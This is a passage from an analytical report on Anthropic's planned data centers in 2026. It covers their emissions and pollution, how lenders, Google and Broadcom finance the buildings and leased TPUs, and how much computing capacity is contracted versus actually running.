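| New, efficient gas plants supply all the grid electricity | 27 million tonnes |
| New wind and solar plants match all the grid electricity | 8 million tonnes |

The last three rows keep the middle case's power use and assume that on-site gas supplies a quarter of it, at half a tonne per megawatt-hour. Changing how the group attributes grid electricity lowers its estimate by about a fifth. The estimate depends more on the group's assumption about average power use and on the kind of new generation Anthropic pays for. The 8 million tonnes is optimistic, because sites that match their demand with wind and solar over a year don't necessarily run on clean power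 every hour.

Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues (2026), at Columbia Business School, report a projection that renewables will supply more than half of data center power by 2030. This is consistent with the campaign group's estimate because the projection covers all the electricity data centers use worldwide, while the group counted only the plants that would run more because of Anthropic. Kim and colleagues also expect gas and coal to remain important in the near term.

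The group's comparison with other technology companies is weaker. The group says Anthropic's 2028 emissions could exceed the combined 2025 emissions from electricity used by Google, Microsoft and Meta. Those total about 33 million tonnes, so the claim is true only if Anthropic's emissions are above the middle case. The three companies' figures also use the average emissions of their local grids, and the same method would give Anthropic a lower total. Some of the emissions also overlap, because Google counts the electricity for TPUs that Anthropic rents in Google's data centers.

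### Anthropic's energy plans and local air pollution

Anthropic says it is working to add geothermal, wind, solar and "emerging technologies" to its energy mix. Better Data Center Project found renewable commitments connected with sites in Norway and Canada but none in the United States. Anthropic's promise to match demand with new generation doesn't require renewable power, since a new gas plant would count. In its 2025 policy proposals, Anthropic also called for faster permits, new transmission lines and quicker grid connections. These changes would help gas plants, but they would probably help wind and solar farms more, because many of those are waiting for a connection.

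*The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* (Worland, 2026) criticizes the company for relying on gas while saying little about the climate. *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* (Yoder, 2026) asks why a company that claims to develop AI safely leaves out its effect on the climate. The criticism is fair as it applies to the United States. Anthropic has explained in some detail how it will protect electricity customers, but it has given no comparable target or schedule for reducing emissions.

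Gas generators also emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs of people living nearby and help form smog. According to Better Data Center Project, 80 percent of the on-site capacity at Anthropic's sites will use simple turbines and engines, which waste more heat and pollute more per unit of electricity than modern combined-cycle plants. Catalytic equipment can remove most of the nitrogen oxides, so the effect on each neighborhood depends heavily on what the air permit requires.

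The campaign group Climate Power used its own pollution tracker to rank Anthropic as a worse polluter than xAI and SpaceX in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026). The ranking probably relies partly on plants that aren't running yet, since Anthropic's largest gas-powered sites are still under construction. Musk's gas-powered data centers near Memphis, by contrast, are already affecting people, and xAI faces a lawsuit over its turbines there.

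Anthropic shares some responsibility for Memphis, because it rents computers there from SpaceX. It could use its payments to press for cleaner power, and it can end the contract early. But SpaceX knows how short of computing Anthropic is, so a threat to leave would be hard to believe.

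## Financing the buildings and the chips

Anthropic agreed to pay for its gas generators, but other companies provide most of the money for its data centers and borrow most of what they spend. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified nearly $50 billion in loans for Anthropic's program with Fluidstack. Google supports the loans for the buildings, and Broadcom supports most of the separate loans for the chips.

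### Why lenders look at the tenant

A lender to a data center is repaid from the rent, so it mostly cares whether the tenant can keep paying for the whole lease. If the rent stops, the lender can usually seize the building, but a huge, specialized building in rural Louisiana isn't worth much without a tenant that needs it.

Lenders usually look first at the tenant's credit rating, an agency's grade of how likely a company is to repay its debts. S&P Global Ratings is one such agency. Insurers hold much of the money available for long loans, and they prefer borrowers with good ratings because they need steady income to pay future claims.

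In February 2026, Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). But it had never issued a bond, and lenders had little evidence of how its income would hold up if a competitor overtook it or the law changed. Shareholders can accept that uncertainty because their shares may multiply in value, while lenders get back at most their money plus interest.

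Lenders charge more for this kind of risk. At Monarch's costs, buildings and power for 10 gigawatts would come to about $178 billion, excluding processors. If developers borrowed all of it, each extra percentage point of interest would cost them $1.8 billion a year, which they would try to recover through the rent.

A richer tenant can solve the problem by guaranteeing the debt itself. When Meta raised $27.3 billion through a separate company for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, it supported the debt, so investors priced the bonds much like Meta's own. Anthropic needed a guarantee from another company, which lenders call a backstop. Google and Broadcom had a reason to provide one because both earn more when Anthropic installs more TPUs.

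### How the money for a building moves

At each Fluidstack site, a developer provides the land, the power connection, the permits and a construction plan. The developer sets up a project company that borrows from institutional investors, builds the data center and owns it. Fluidstack leases the space and starts paying rent on each part when it opens, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. The project company uses the rent to repay its loans with interest, and its owners keep the rest.

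Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of these loans at five sites, which together have 1.43 gigawatts of usable compute power. The last column of the table shows each site's loans divided by its capacity.

| Site | Developer | Usable compute power | Loans | Loans per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
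| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

At least some of the sites Anthropic announced in November 2025 are therefore projects that TeraWulf and Cipher were already building with Fluidstack.

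Loans per megawatt are much larger at River Bend and Meridian Arc. Construction may cost more there, but lenders also seem to have accepted more debt for the same rent. The loans equal about 3.4 years of average rent at Abernathy, 4.8 years at Lake Mariner and 7 years at River Bend. River Bend's financing came several months after Lake Mariner's, so investors may have become more comfortable with such deals. River Bend's lease is also longer, which allows more time for repayment.

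Lake Mariner, in New York, is the best documented of the five. TeraWulf raised the $3.2 billion for it by selling bonds that pay 7.75 percent interest and fall due in 2030 (TeraWulf, 2025). Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. The lease should bring in $6.7 billion over the first ten years, according to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, a notice from Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TeraWulf on the financing.

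Google promised to cover up to $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at Lake Mariner, which equals the bonds and is less than half of the rent. Google's backstop also matches the bonds at Abernathy. Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack* gives that backstop as $1.3 billion, against $9.5 billion of rent over 25 years. Google has therefore promised roughly enough to repay the lenders. If Fluidstack stopped paying and nobody else took the space, TeraWulf's shareholders would lose the remaining rent.

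In return for the promise that let TeraWulf borrow, Google received warrants for about 14 percent of TeraWulf. Warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price, so Google shares in the gain if TeraWulf prospers.

Google has made similar promises elsewhere. According to Dina, Google had guaranteed $44 billion of rent by August 2026. That is nearly three times the loans at the five sites, so the total probably covers rent over whole leases, other tenants' sites, or both.

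### If the rent stops

If Anthropic stopped paying for its space at Lake Mariner, Fluidstack would still owe TeraWulf the rent and would have to pay it from its own funds or find another customer. Fluidstack probably couldn't keep covering the rent for long if Anthropic stopped paying at all five sites at once.

Under August 2025 agreements that TeraWulf disclosed to investors, its subsidiary would notify Google if Fluidstack missed a payment or became insolvent. Google could then choose to pay a termination fee. According to Epoch AI, it could instead pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

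If Google took over the lease, it could use the building for its own computers, and the lenders would still get their money from the rent. If it paid the fee instead, the money would go toward the project's debt, and TeraWulf would have an empty building with little or no debt on it. TeraWulf's project company would own the building in both cases, and the lenders could take it only if the debt remained unpaid.

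Google would presumably choose the cheaper option. While data centers are scarce, that would probably mean keeping the space. In a glut, it would be cheaper to pay the fee and leave, so TeraWulf is most likely to get its building back when few other companies want it.

The backstop takes effect only when the lease for each building starts, so Google doesn't protect lenders if TeraWulf fails to finish a building. TeraWulf has promised to fund the construction itself if the money runs short, but it is a much weaker company than Google. This is probably one reason the bonds pay 7.75 percent even with Google's support.

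Fluidstack could also fail while Anthropic was still paying its bills. Google would then have a good reason to take over the lease and let Anthropic stay, since Anthropic would be a paying customer with a building full of TPUs.

### How the money for the chips moves

In June 2026, Apollo (2026) announced the AI XPV Platform with Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone. Its first transaction, worth about $35 billion, would supply more than 1 gigawatt of computing at Fluidstack's sites. A special-purpose vehicle (a company created for one transaction) borrows the money, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.

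Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt in three parts. Atlas SP Partners, which belongs to Apollo, added $0.8 billion of equity and owns the vehicle.

| Part | Amount | Return | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No |

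The vehicle repays the A notes before the B notes and pays its owner last. The A2 investors have both Broadcom's promise and an earlier claim on the money, so Broadcom's support is worth at most the gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

The lenders release their money in about 16 stages as the computers arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it. Staging the loans also means that investors earn less on the money they have set aside, and some declined to take part for that reason, according to 张's Wallstreetcn article *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*.

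张 quotes a person familiar with the deal as saying that the leases start when the data centers are ready. So if a building is late, the vehicle and its lenders seem to share some of the cost of the idle computers with Anthropic.

Anthropic will repay the debt in full over the five years. If it pays in equal installments at an average interest rate of 6 percent, it will pay about $8.2 billion a year once all the chips are running. That is roughly $8 million per megawatt per year, excluding the cost of the building and electricity.

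The building and chip loans total $49.7 billion, almost exactly the $50 billion that Anthropic said it would invest with Fluidstack. The $50 billion therefore probably covered the chips as well as the buildings, for about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. The comparison is inexact because the developers also put in some of their own money, and the "more than 1 gigawatt" of chips may not fill all five sites.

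### If Anthropic stops paying for the chips

After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease and use the chips or find another customer for them. The vehicle would still own the chips, and Broadcom's payments would repay the lenders. If Broadcom does neither, the vehicle sells the chips. 董 explains in *标杆“芯片融资”交易* that if the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom has to cover the whole shortfall on the A notes. Broadcom's maximum exposure is reportedly $29 billion.

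Suppose all the chips start running at the same time and Anthropic stops paying two years later. With equal installments, it would still owe about $22 billion. If each part of the debt had shrunk at the same rate, that would be $19 billion of A notes and $3 billion of B notes. The outcome would depend on the price of used TPUs.

| Chips sell for | A investors get from the sale | Broadcom pays | B investors get | Left for the owner |
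|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $19 billion | Nothing | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $14 billion | $14 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $7 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

Broadcom loses money only if Anthropic defaults and the chips also sell for too little, but the two events would probably happen together. Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI collapses or if newer chips make its computers uncompetitive, and either would also lower the price of used TPUs. Few companies outside Google have much experience running TPUs, so there may not be many buyers.

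The lenders had to accept some of this risk with limited information. 张 reports that some bidders couldn't see Anthropic's financial data before the company filed for its stock market listing. Outsiders had even less information. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the details of the chip vehicle spread across the filings of four other companies.

Smalera notes that Anthropic reportedly intended to keep the arrangement off its balance sheet, so that the debt would belong to the vehicle. Anthropic would still have to make the payments. US accounting rules generally require a company to record a long lease as a liability once it begins, so much of the cost should appear in Anthropic's accounts as the computers start operating.

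### Two larger chip deals

On 26 October 2026, Broadcom and four financial firms announced a second chip-leasing vehicle for Anthropic, worth $63 billion, with deliveries from 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the debt with the first claim on the chips, and Blackstone is committing money to the debt with the second claim. Broadcom again supports only the safer, first-claim debt. At the first vehicle's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion would pay for roughly 1.8 gigawatts of chips.

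Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Anthropic committed $125.2 billion to lease TPU capacity for five years. Broadcom could finance up to $42 billion of that, about a third. The $63 billion vehicle may well pay for chips under the same lease, so these amounts can't simply be added together.

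When Anthropic uses the $42 billion, it gives Broadcom notes, which are written promises to pay later, instead of paying the quarterly rent in cash. Under the contract, the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a breach (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes, after five years it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9 percent or $1.90 billion at 13 percent.

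This is expensive compared with the 5.75 percent on the A2 notes, so Anthropic will probably use it only if cash is short. Broadcom might also end up with shares, because the notes can convert into Anthropic stock. Anthropic didn't expect to sell any of the notes before its stock market listing.

The loan has limits as an emergency reserve. Anthropic warned investors that some defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and also limit its use of the $42 billion to pay them. It has put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more, which it would struggle to do if it had already missed payments.

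### Theseus Infrastructure

Developers, some of which mined bitcoin until recently, supply most of the equity at the Fluidstack sites. Theseus Infrastructure, announced in August 2026, has much richer owners. Macquarie's funds and GIC will supply most of the equity for each of its data centers. The first will be in the United States.

Equity absorbs losses first, so lenders want some in place before they commit their own money. If the owners of a $10 billion campus borrowed 80 percent of its cost, they would need to provide the other $2 billion, and more than $1 billion of that would come from Macquarie's funds and GIC. They would wait years for the first rent. Infrastructure funds and sovereign wealth funds are well suited to this because their investors want steady income over decades and don't need the money back soon.

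According to the announcement, the two owners will provide "the majority of the equity" for the buildings. Neither Anthropic nor its partners have named a source for the rest, which could come from a local developer, another fund or Anthropic itself. Dina's statement that Anthropic will not fund the buildings is therefore probably right for most of the money, but may not be right for all of it.

If Anthropic stopped paying rent at a Theseus site, Macquarie's funds and GIC would bear losses before the lenders. They would keep the building if another tenant's rent could repay the debt, and would probably lose it otherwise. The partners have not mentioned a backstop from Google. If there is none, lenders will have to rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent, which they didn't have to do at Lake Mariner, though Anthropic was a much larger business by August than it had been in February.

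Theseus is so far a credible source of equity for future buildings. Its founders disclosed no budget, capacity, sites or schedule, so it's hard to say how much it adds to the 10-gigawatt plan.

### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

Critics call arrangements like these circular financing. Broadcom's promise helps the vehicle borrow, and the vehicle spends the money on Broadcom's products. Broadcom then records a sale that its own credit made possible. If many sales happen this way, demand for its chips can look stronger than it would be if customers had to borrow on their own.

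Several companies have more than one role in the financing. capefearadvisors notes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, and that Apollo sponsors the vehicle, takes its first losses and buys its senior notes. Google's parent company owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, according to 张, who adds that Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom while lending to investors in the deal. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

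These overlaps make a failure more dangerous. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose a large cloud customer and much of the value of its Anthropic shares just as landlords called on its guarantees. Broadcom would lose what Reuters expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027 and might also have to pay the A investors. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing.

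Broadcom is the more exposed of the two backers. In May 2026 it had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion of cash. The most it could owe on the first vehicle was $29 billion, about one and a half times its cash. S&P called the effect on Broadcom's credit mildly negative. The second vehicle would add about $55 billion if Broadcom supports the same proportion of its debt. The total would then exceed Broadcom's own debt in May, although the first commitment will shrink as Anthropic pays.

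In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still cautious about using the company's balance sheet this way, according to a person cited by 张. He changed his mind partly because Nvidia was using its own money to help customers buy chips. Competition gives Broadcom a good reason to offer guarantees, but it could also lead suppliers to back customers they would otherwise turn down.

Epoch AI's analysis contains the best reply to the critics. Insurers, banks and private credit funds supply nearly all the cash, and Google and Broadcom pay only after a default. Investors also lent $4.5 billion to the first vehicle without Broadcom's support, so some were willing to rely on Anthropic and the value of the chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025. On this view, the suppliers are lending their credit to a fast-growing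 business that will soon be able to borrow on its own.

Where that revenue comes from matters more than how the loans are structured. Around 2000, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent heavily to young phone companies that had few paying customers, and lost a lot of money when those companies failed. Anthropic, by contrast, has demand from businesses that don't help finance it. Some of its revenue comes from the cloud companies that invest in it, so the arrangement is at most partly circular. The concentration of risk is a more serious problem than the circularity, and rapid growth doesn't remove it.

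Epoch AI also overstates the risk the lenders took. It says that much of the financing came together in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. That may be true of most building loans, but the $34.5 billion for chips is 69 percent of the total. Investors were still placing orders for that part in late May, after Anthropic had announced the $47 billion revenue figure, which was more than three times the February figure.

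The $63 billion deal in October supports Epoch AI's main conclusion that a lack of financing was unlikely to hold Anthropic back in the near term. It is less clear that the same method can pay for 10 gigawatts. At the first deals' prices, 10 gigawatts of usable compute power would take about $106 billion of building loans and $345 billion of chip loans. If Broadcom backed the same share as before, it would have to promise about $300 billion, though not all at once. It could hardly do that unless its sales of AI chips grew as fast as it expects, from about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 to $230 billion in fiscal 2028. Otherwise, more lenders would have to accept Anthropic's promise alone.

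Tan wants the AI XPV Platform to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for several AI companies, including OpenAI. 张 estimates that this could involve $700 billion of chips, and quotes Morgan Stanley as expecting fundraising for AI in US capital markets to pass $1 trillion by 2028. Anthropic would need a large part of that money and would compete for it with OpenAI and the big cloud companies.

### Nvidia's possible guarantee for OpenAI

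OpenAI had a similar problem with the 10-gigawatt campus it wanted to lease in Ohio. According to a June 2026 report, Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing OpenAI's lease and the loans of the campus's developer, SB Energy. Nvidia's motive would be much the same as Google's, since a guarantee would help fill the buildings with Nvidia's chips instead of a competitor's.

The Ohio guarantee would be far larger than any Google has made for a single Anthropic site. The campus's buildings and power could cost about $178 billion, compared with $5.7 billion of loans at Meridian Arc, the largest of the five Fluidstack projects. Nvidia could limit its guarantee to one phase at a time, but the company would still depend heavily on one tenant at one site.

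Google would also have an easier time after a default. It runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and could move its own work into an empty building. Nvidia mostly sells chips to other companies, so it would have to find a new tenant for a campus that few could fill. But Nvidia generates far more cash than Broadcom and could survive a larger loss.

Google had signed its promises for Lake Mariner and Abernathy by the end of 2025, while Nvidia's was only under discussion in June. The Nvidia discussions show that lenders worried about OpenAI's credit too, even though OpenAI was better known and had announced much larger projects.

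### Five-year chips in 20-year buildings

The chips, buildings and power supply at Anthropic's sites all run on different schedules.

| Contract | Length |
|---|---|
| TPU lease from the first chip vehicle | 5 years |
| Bonds for the Lake Mariner buildings | About 5 years, due in 2030 |
| Lake Mariner lease | 10 years, with options for 10 more |
| River Bend lease | 15 years |
| TeraWulf lease in Kentucky | 20 years, with options for 10 more |
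| Some of Anthropic's power contracts | 20 years |
| Abernathy lease | 25 years |

Lenders have good reason to make shorter loans for chips than for buildings. Chips lose much of their value within five years, so a 20-year loan for them would have no useful collateral for most of its term. A building lasts for decades, and a developer that had to recover the building's cost in five years would charge a very high rent.

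Over a 20-year building lease, Anthropic would need to install about four sets of chips, unless it ran old chips for longer. In Kentucky, where one set of computers costs about $10 billion, it would have to raise roughly $40 billion for four sets at today's prices. If lenders refused to finance the second set, Anthropic would still owe an average of $950 million a year in rent for the building, along with any fixed charges for power.

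Anthropic might keep using the first set of chips after five years, but the financing vehicle owns them. Atlas SP, which owns the vehicle, would gain if the chips were still worth a lot. Anthropic would have to buy them or agree on a new lease, unless the original contract already gives it the right to keep using them.

The chips and buildings also depend on each other during the first five years. If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs at River Bend, the vehicle could remove and sell them. The halls would then earn nothing, and Anthropic would have less money to pay Fluidstack. A default on the chips could lead to a default on the building, which would involve Google as well as Broadcom. Google and Broadcom would probably do best to leave the chips in place and let Google run them, but their separate promises don't oblige them to cooperate.

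TeraWulf's Lake Mariner should earn about $670 million a year in rent and pay $248 million a year in interest. Even if TeraWulf spent nothing on running costs and put all the remaining rent toward the debt for four years, it would still owe about $1.5 billion when the bonds fall due in 2030. It will have to refinance that amount or find the money elsewhere.

New lenders may get less protection from Google. TeraWulf said in its *WULF Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that Google's backing included protection against early termination for the first six years. If the leases start in late 2026 and all have the same term, only about two years of that protection will remain in 2030. Anthropic's first five-year TPU leases will start to end around mid-2031, so it will be seeking money to replace its chips soon after TeraWulf has to refinance the buildings.

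## Counting how much capacity has been secured

By October 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for about 15 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 10 gigawatts it was discussing in February. But it will rent most of that from cloud companies, and the February plan was mainly about data centers that Anthropic would control itself. Its publicly known contracts for data centers it would control total about 2 gigawatts.

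### Five ways to count

A headline figure in gigawatts can refer to any of five counts:

- Discussed capacity is an amount that executives have talked about or are still negotiating. The 10 gigawatts of February belongs here, and so does the gigawatt that Anthropic may lease from Stream.
- Capacity under a letter of intent has a site but no signed lease.
- Contracted capacity has a signed agreement behind it. The supplier may not have chosen a location yet.
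- Capacity at a named site is contracted capacity that outsiders can match to a particular campus.
- Running capacity consists of computers that are switched on and working for Anthropic.

| Count | All of Anthropic's capacity | Capacity Anthropic controls |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed | No overall figure | At least 10 GW (February 2026) |
| Letter of intent | No overall figure | Over 1 GW (June 2026) |
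| Contracted | About 15 GW (October 2026) | About 2 GW of buildings |
| Named site | 5.9 to 9.6 GW (October 2026) | About 1.8 GW |
| Running | Roughly 2 to 3 GW (third quarter of 2026) | At least one facility, size not public |

The 15-gigawatt figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. According to ServerNews's summary of the article, Anthropic has signed deals for 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025 and had reserved another 1 to 2 gigawatts earlier. The total could therefore be almost 17 gigawatts.

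Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to particular sites, which leaves at least 5 gigawatts without a known location. A cloud provider can promise computing power before it decides which of its data centers will supply it, so this gap isn't necessarily a bad sign. But outsiders can't check construction progress for that capacity until they know where it will be located.

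### The main agreements

| Partner | Signed | Capacity | Type of contract | Start | Possible double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025, expanded in 2026 | Over 1 GW | Cloud rental | 2026 | None known |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | Cloud rental | November 2026 | None known |
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | 1.43 GW at five sites | Dedicated buildings | 2026 | With the first chip vehicle |
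| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Cloud rental | May 2026 | With capacity reserved before October 2025 |
| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | TPU supply | 2027 | With leased buildings |
| CoreWeave | April 2026 | Not public | Cloud rental | Second half of 2026 | None known |
| SpaceX | May 2026, extended until October | Over 0.3 GW at first | Cloud rental, 90 days' notice | May 2026 | None known |
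| First chip vehicle (Broadcom, Apollo, Blackstone) | June 2026 | Over 1 GW | Chip lease | In stages, mostly by summer 2027 | With Fluidstack |
| TeraWulf | July 2026 | 0.40 GW | Building lease | Second half of 2027 | With TPU supply |
| Riot Platforms | August 2026 | About 0.19 GW, estimated from the rent | Probably a building lease | Not public | With TPU supply |
| Nscale | August 2026 | 0.46 GW | Cloud rental | Early 2028 | None known |
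| AMD | By September 2026 | Up to 2 GW | Chip supply | First half of 2027 | With any building that houses the chips |
| Volta Infra, Norway | 2026 | 0.13 GW | Probably a cloud rental | Not public | None known |

In June 2026, Converge Digest collected the capacity figures for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and the first chip vehicle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the dates of the Amazon and Microsoft contracts. The Volta figure comes from Forkast.

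Some smaller entries have little documentation. capefearadvisors found that CoreWeave announced its deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but did not mention it in any securities filing. Parekh counts more than a dozen suppliers besides Amazon, Google and SpaceX, so the table is incomplete.

### Where the same gigawatt appears twice

The figures in the table add up to 16.4 gigawatts, but that total includes some capacity twice. A data center needs both a building and chips, and Anthropic increasingly contracts for them separately. If it leases a 400-megawatt building from one company and 400 megawatts of TPUs from another, it gets 400 megawatts of computing capacity, but the two press releases add up to 800 megawatts.

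The first chip vehicle is the clearest case of capacity that could be counted twice. Converge Digest expects it to supply much of the hardware for the Fluidstack campuses. Smalera places the vehicle's chips in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, and Fluidstack has known sites in at least the first three. The vehicle's gigawatt should therefore count only once.

Converge Digest also describes the vehicle's hardware as separate from Google's TPUs. Since the vehicle buys TPUs, the description may mean only that the chips won't be housed in Google's own data centers.

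Some of the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom will probably go into the TeraWulf and Riot buildings. Removing those two buildings and the chip vehicle from the sum leaves 14.8 gigawatts. This matches The Information's count exactly, but partly by luck, because the two lists can't be identical.

AMD's chips may go into buildings that already appear in the table, which would lower the total from 14.8 to 12.8 gigawatts. Amazon's 5 gigawatts may also include some of what Anthropic reserved before October 2025, since the agreement covers Trainium2, the chip that Project Rainier was already using. In that case, the earlier 1 to 2 gigawatts shouldn't be added to the 14.8.

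The table also mixes two measures of power. The figures for Fluidstack, TeraWulf and Nscale are for usable compute power, but the large cloud companies often don't specify which measure they use in their announcements. River Bend, for example, has 245 megawatts of usable compute power and 330 megawatts in total.

### Ceilings and guaranteed spending

Amazon's 5 gigawatts is the largest number in the table and one of the least firm. Converge Digest describes it as a long-term ceiling. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, or $11 billion a year, which is too little to rent 5 gigawatts of computers for the whole period.

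Parekh cites an estimate that the chips for River Bend's 245 megawatts would cost about $200 million a month to rent from a cloud provider at long-term rates, or $9.8 million per megawatt per year. At that price, Amazon's minimum would pay for 1.1 gigawatts. Amazon may charge less for Trainium, but even at half the price, the minimum would pay for less than half of the 5 gigawatts.

The next table applies the same test to Microsoft and AMD. It uses $16 million per megawatt per year for Microsoft, which supplies Nvidia computers, and Monarch's processor cost of $34.8 billion per gigawatt for AMD.

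| Partner | Announced capacity | Minimum or expected spending | Capacity this would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | $11.0 billion a year | 1.1 GW |
| Microsoft | Up to 1 GW | $6.7 billion a year | 0.4 GW |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW | Over $20 billion in total | 0.6 GW |

Replacing the three ceilings with these amounts would lower the total from 14.8 gigawatts to about 9. Anthropic will probably use more than the minimum, because it has been short of computing power for years, but it could stop at roughly 9 gigawatts without breaking these contracts. So "15 gigawatts contracted" means that suppliers have agreed to provide up to that much, not that Anthropic has agreed to pay for all of it.

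The SpaceX entry is probably too low. The 0.3 gigawatts covers only the first data center. Forlini reports a series of deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, which would pay for about 2 gigawatts at $16 million per megawatt per year. The SpaceX capacity is also the least secure in the table, because of the 90-day exit clause that Willison quotes.

### Capacity that Anthropic controls

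Fluidstack's five sites, TeraWulf's Kentucky campus and the Riot deal together provide about 2.0 gigawatts. This total excludes capacity rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nscale or Volta, because renting from them doesn't give Anthropic control of a data center.

The February goal may include cloud rentals, though Anthropic's plan to lease data centers makes that unlikely. If it does, Anthropic passed 10 gigawatts of contracted capacity in April 2026. Its contracts with Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack covered about 3.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and two large agreements in April raised the total to 11.9.

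Anthropic also leases chips directly, and it seems to have more of them than the known buildings can hold. As of October, it had committed $125.2 billion to a five-year TPU lease. Forlini says this excludes interest, so it should be close to the price of the chips. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, the price in the first chip vehicle, the commitment would pay for 3.6 gigawatts.

That is almost exactly the 3.5 gigawatts that Google and Broadcom announced in April, so both figures probably refer to the same chips. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story about a September draft of the S-1, offers another check. It puts Anthropic's total obligations under Broadcom-related leases at $161.2 billion. Subtracting the $125.2 billion leaves $36 billion, the size of the first vehicle in Smalera's account.

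Anthropic has therefore arranged about 4.6 gigawatts of chips outside the ordinary cloud contracts, compared with 2.0 gigawatts of buildings. Google could house some of the remaining TPUs in its own data centers, or Anthropic may have leased buildings that neither it nor the landlords have announced.

### What is running now, and when the rest should arrive

Anthropic has not published how much capacity it is using. The nearest substitute is a series by the newsletter Measured AI, which Parekh reproduces.

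| Year | Capacity | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | |
| 2026 | 5 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 4.5 GW |
| 2028 | Over 15 GW | Over 5.5 GW |

For comparison, Parekh puts Microsoft's entire Azure cloud at about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2023. The series covers everything Anthropic uses, including rented computers. Even the 2026 figure is a projection, and it looks high given Anthropic's spending.

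Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $39 billion at an annual rate. At $9.8 million to $16 million per megawatt per year, that would pay for 2.5 to 4.0 gigawatts. The real figure is probably lower, because $5.0 billion of the quarter's spending went on short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If short-term contracts cost twice as much, the range would be 1.8 to 3.0 gigawatts.

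Adding up the announced schedules gives a similar result. Converge Digest expected nearly 1 gigawatt from Amazon by the end of 2026 and more than 1 gigawatt from Google during the year. SpaceX's first 0.3 gigawatts brings the total to about 2.3 gigawatts. CoreWeave, later SpaceX deals and the first Fluidstack building would add to that, while Microsoft's contract only began in November.

Measured AI's figure of 5 gigawatts could still be right if a lot of capacity opens in the last weeks of the year, or if the figure is for total site power. At River Bend's ratio, 3 gigawatts of usable compute power would require 4 gigawatts from the grid.

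According to the series, Anthropic would pass 10 gigawatts of total capacity early in 2028. The 2028 figure is the most optimistic, because it requires suppliers to deliver within about two years nearly everything they have promised. Amazon's contract runs until 2036, and inter.capital's *meet the father of claude* says Broadcom will supply the 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 through 2031. If either company spreads its deliveries over the full term, the total for 2028 will be well below 15 gigawatts.

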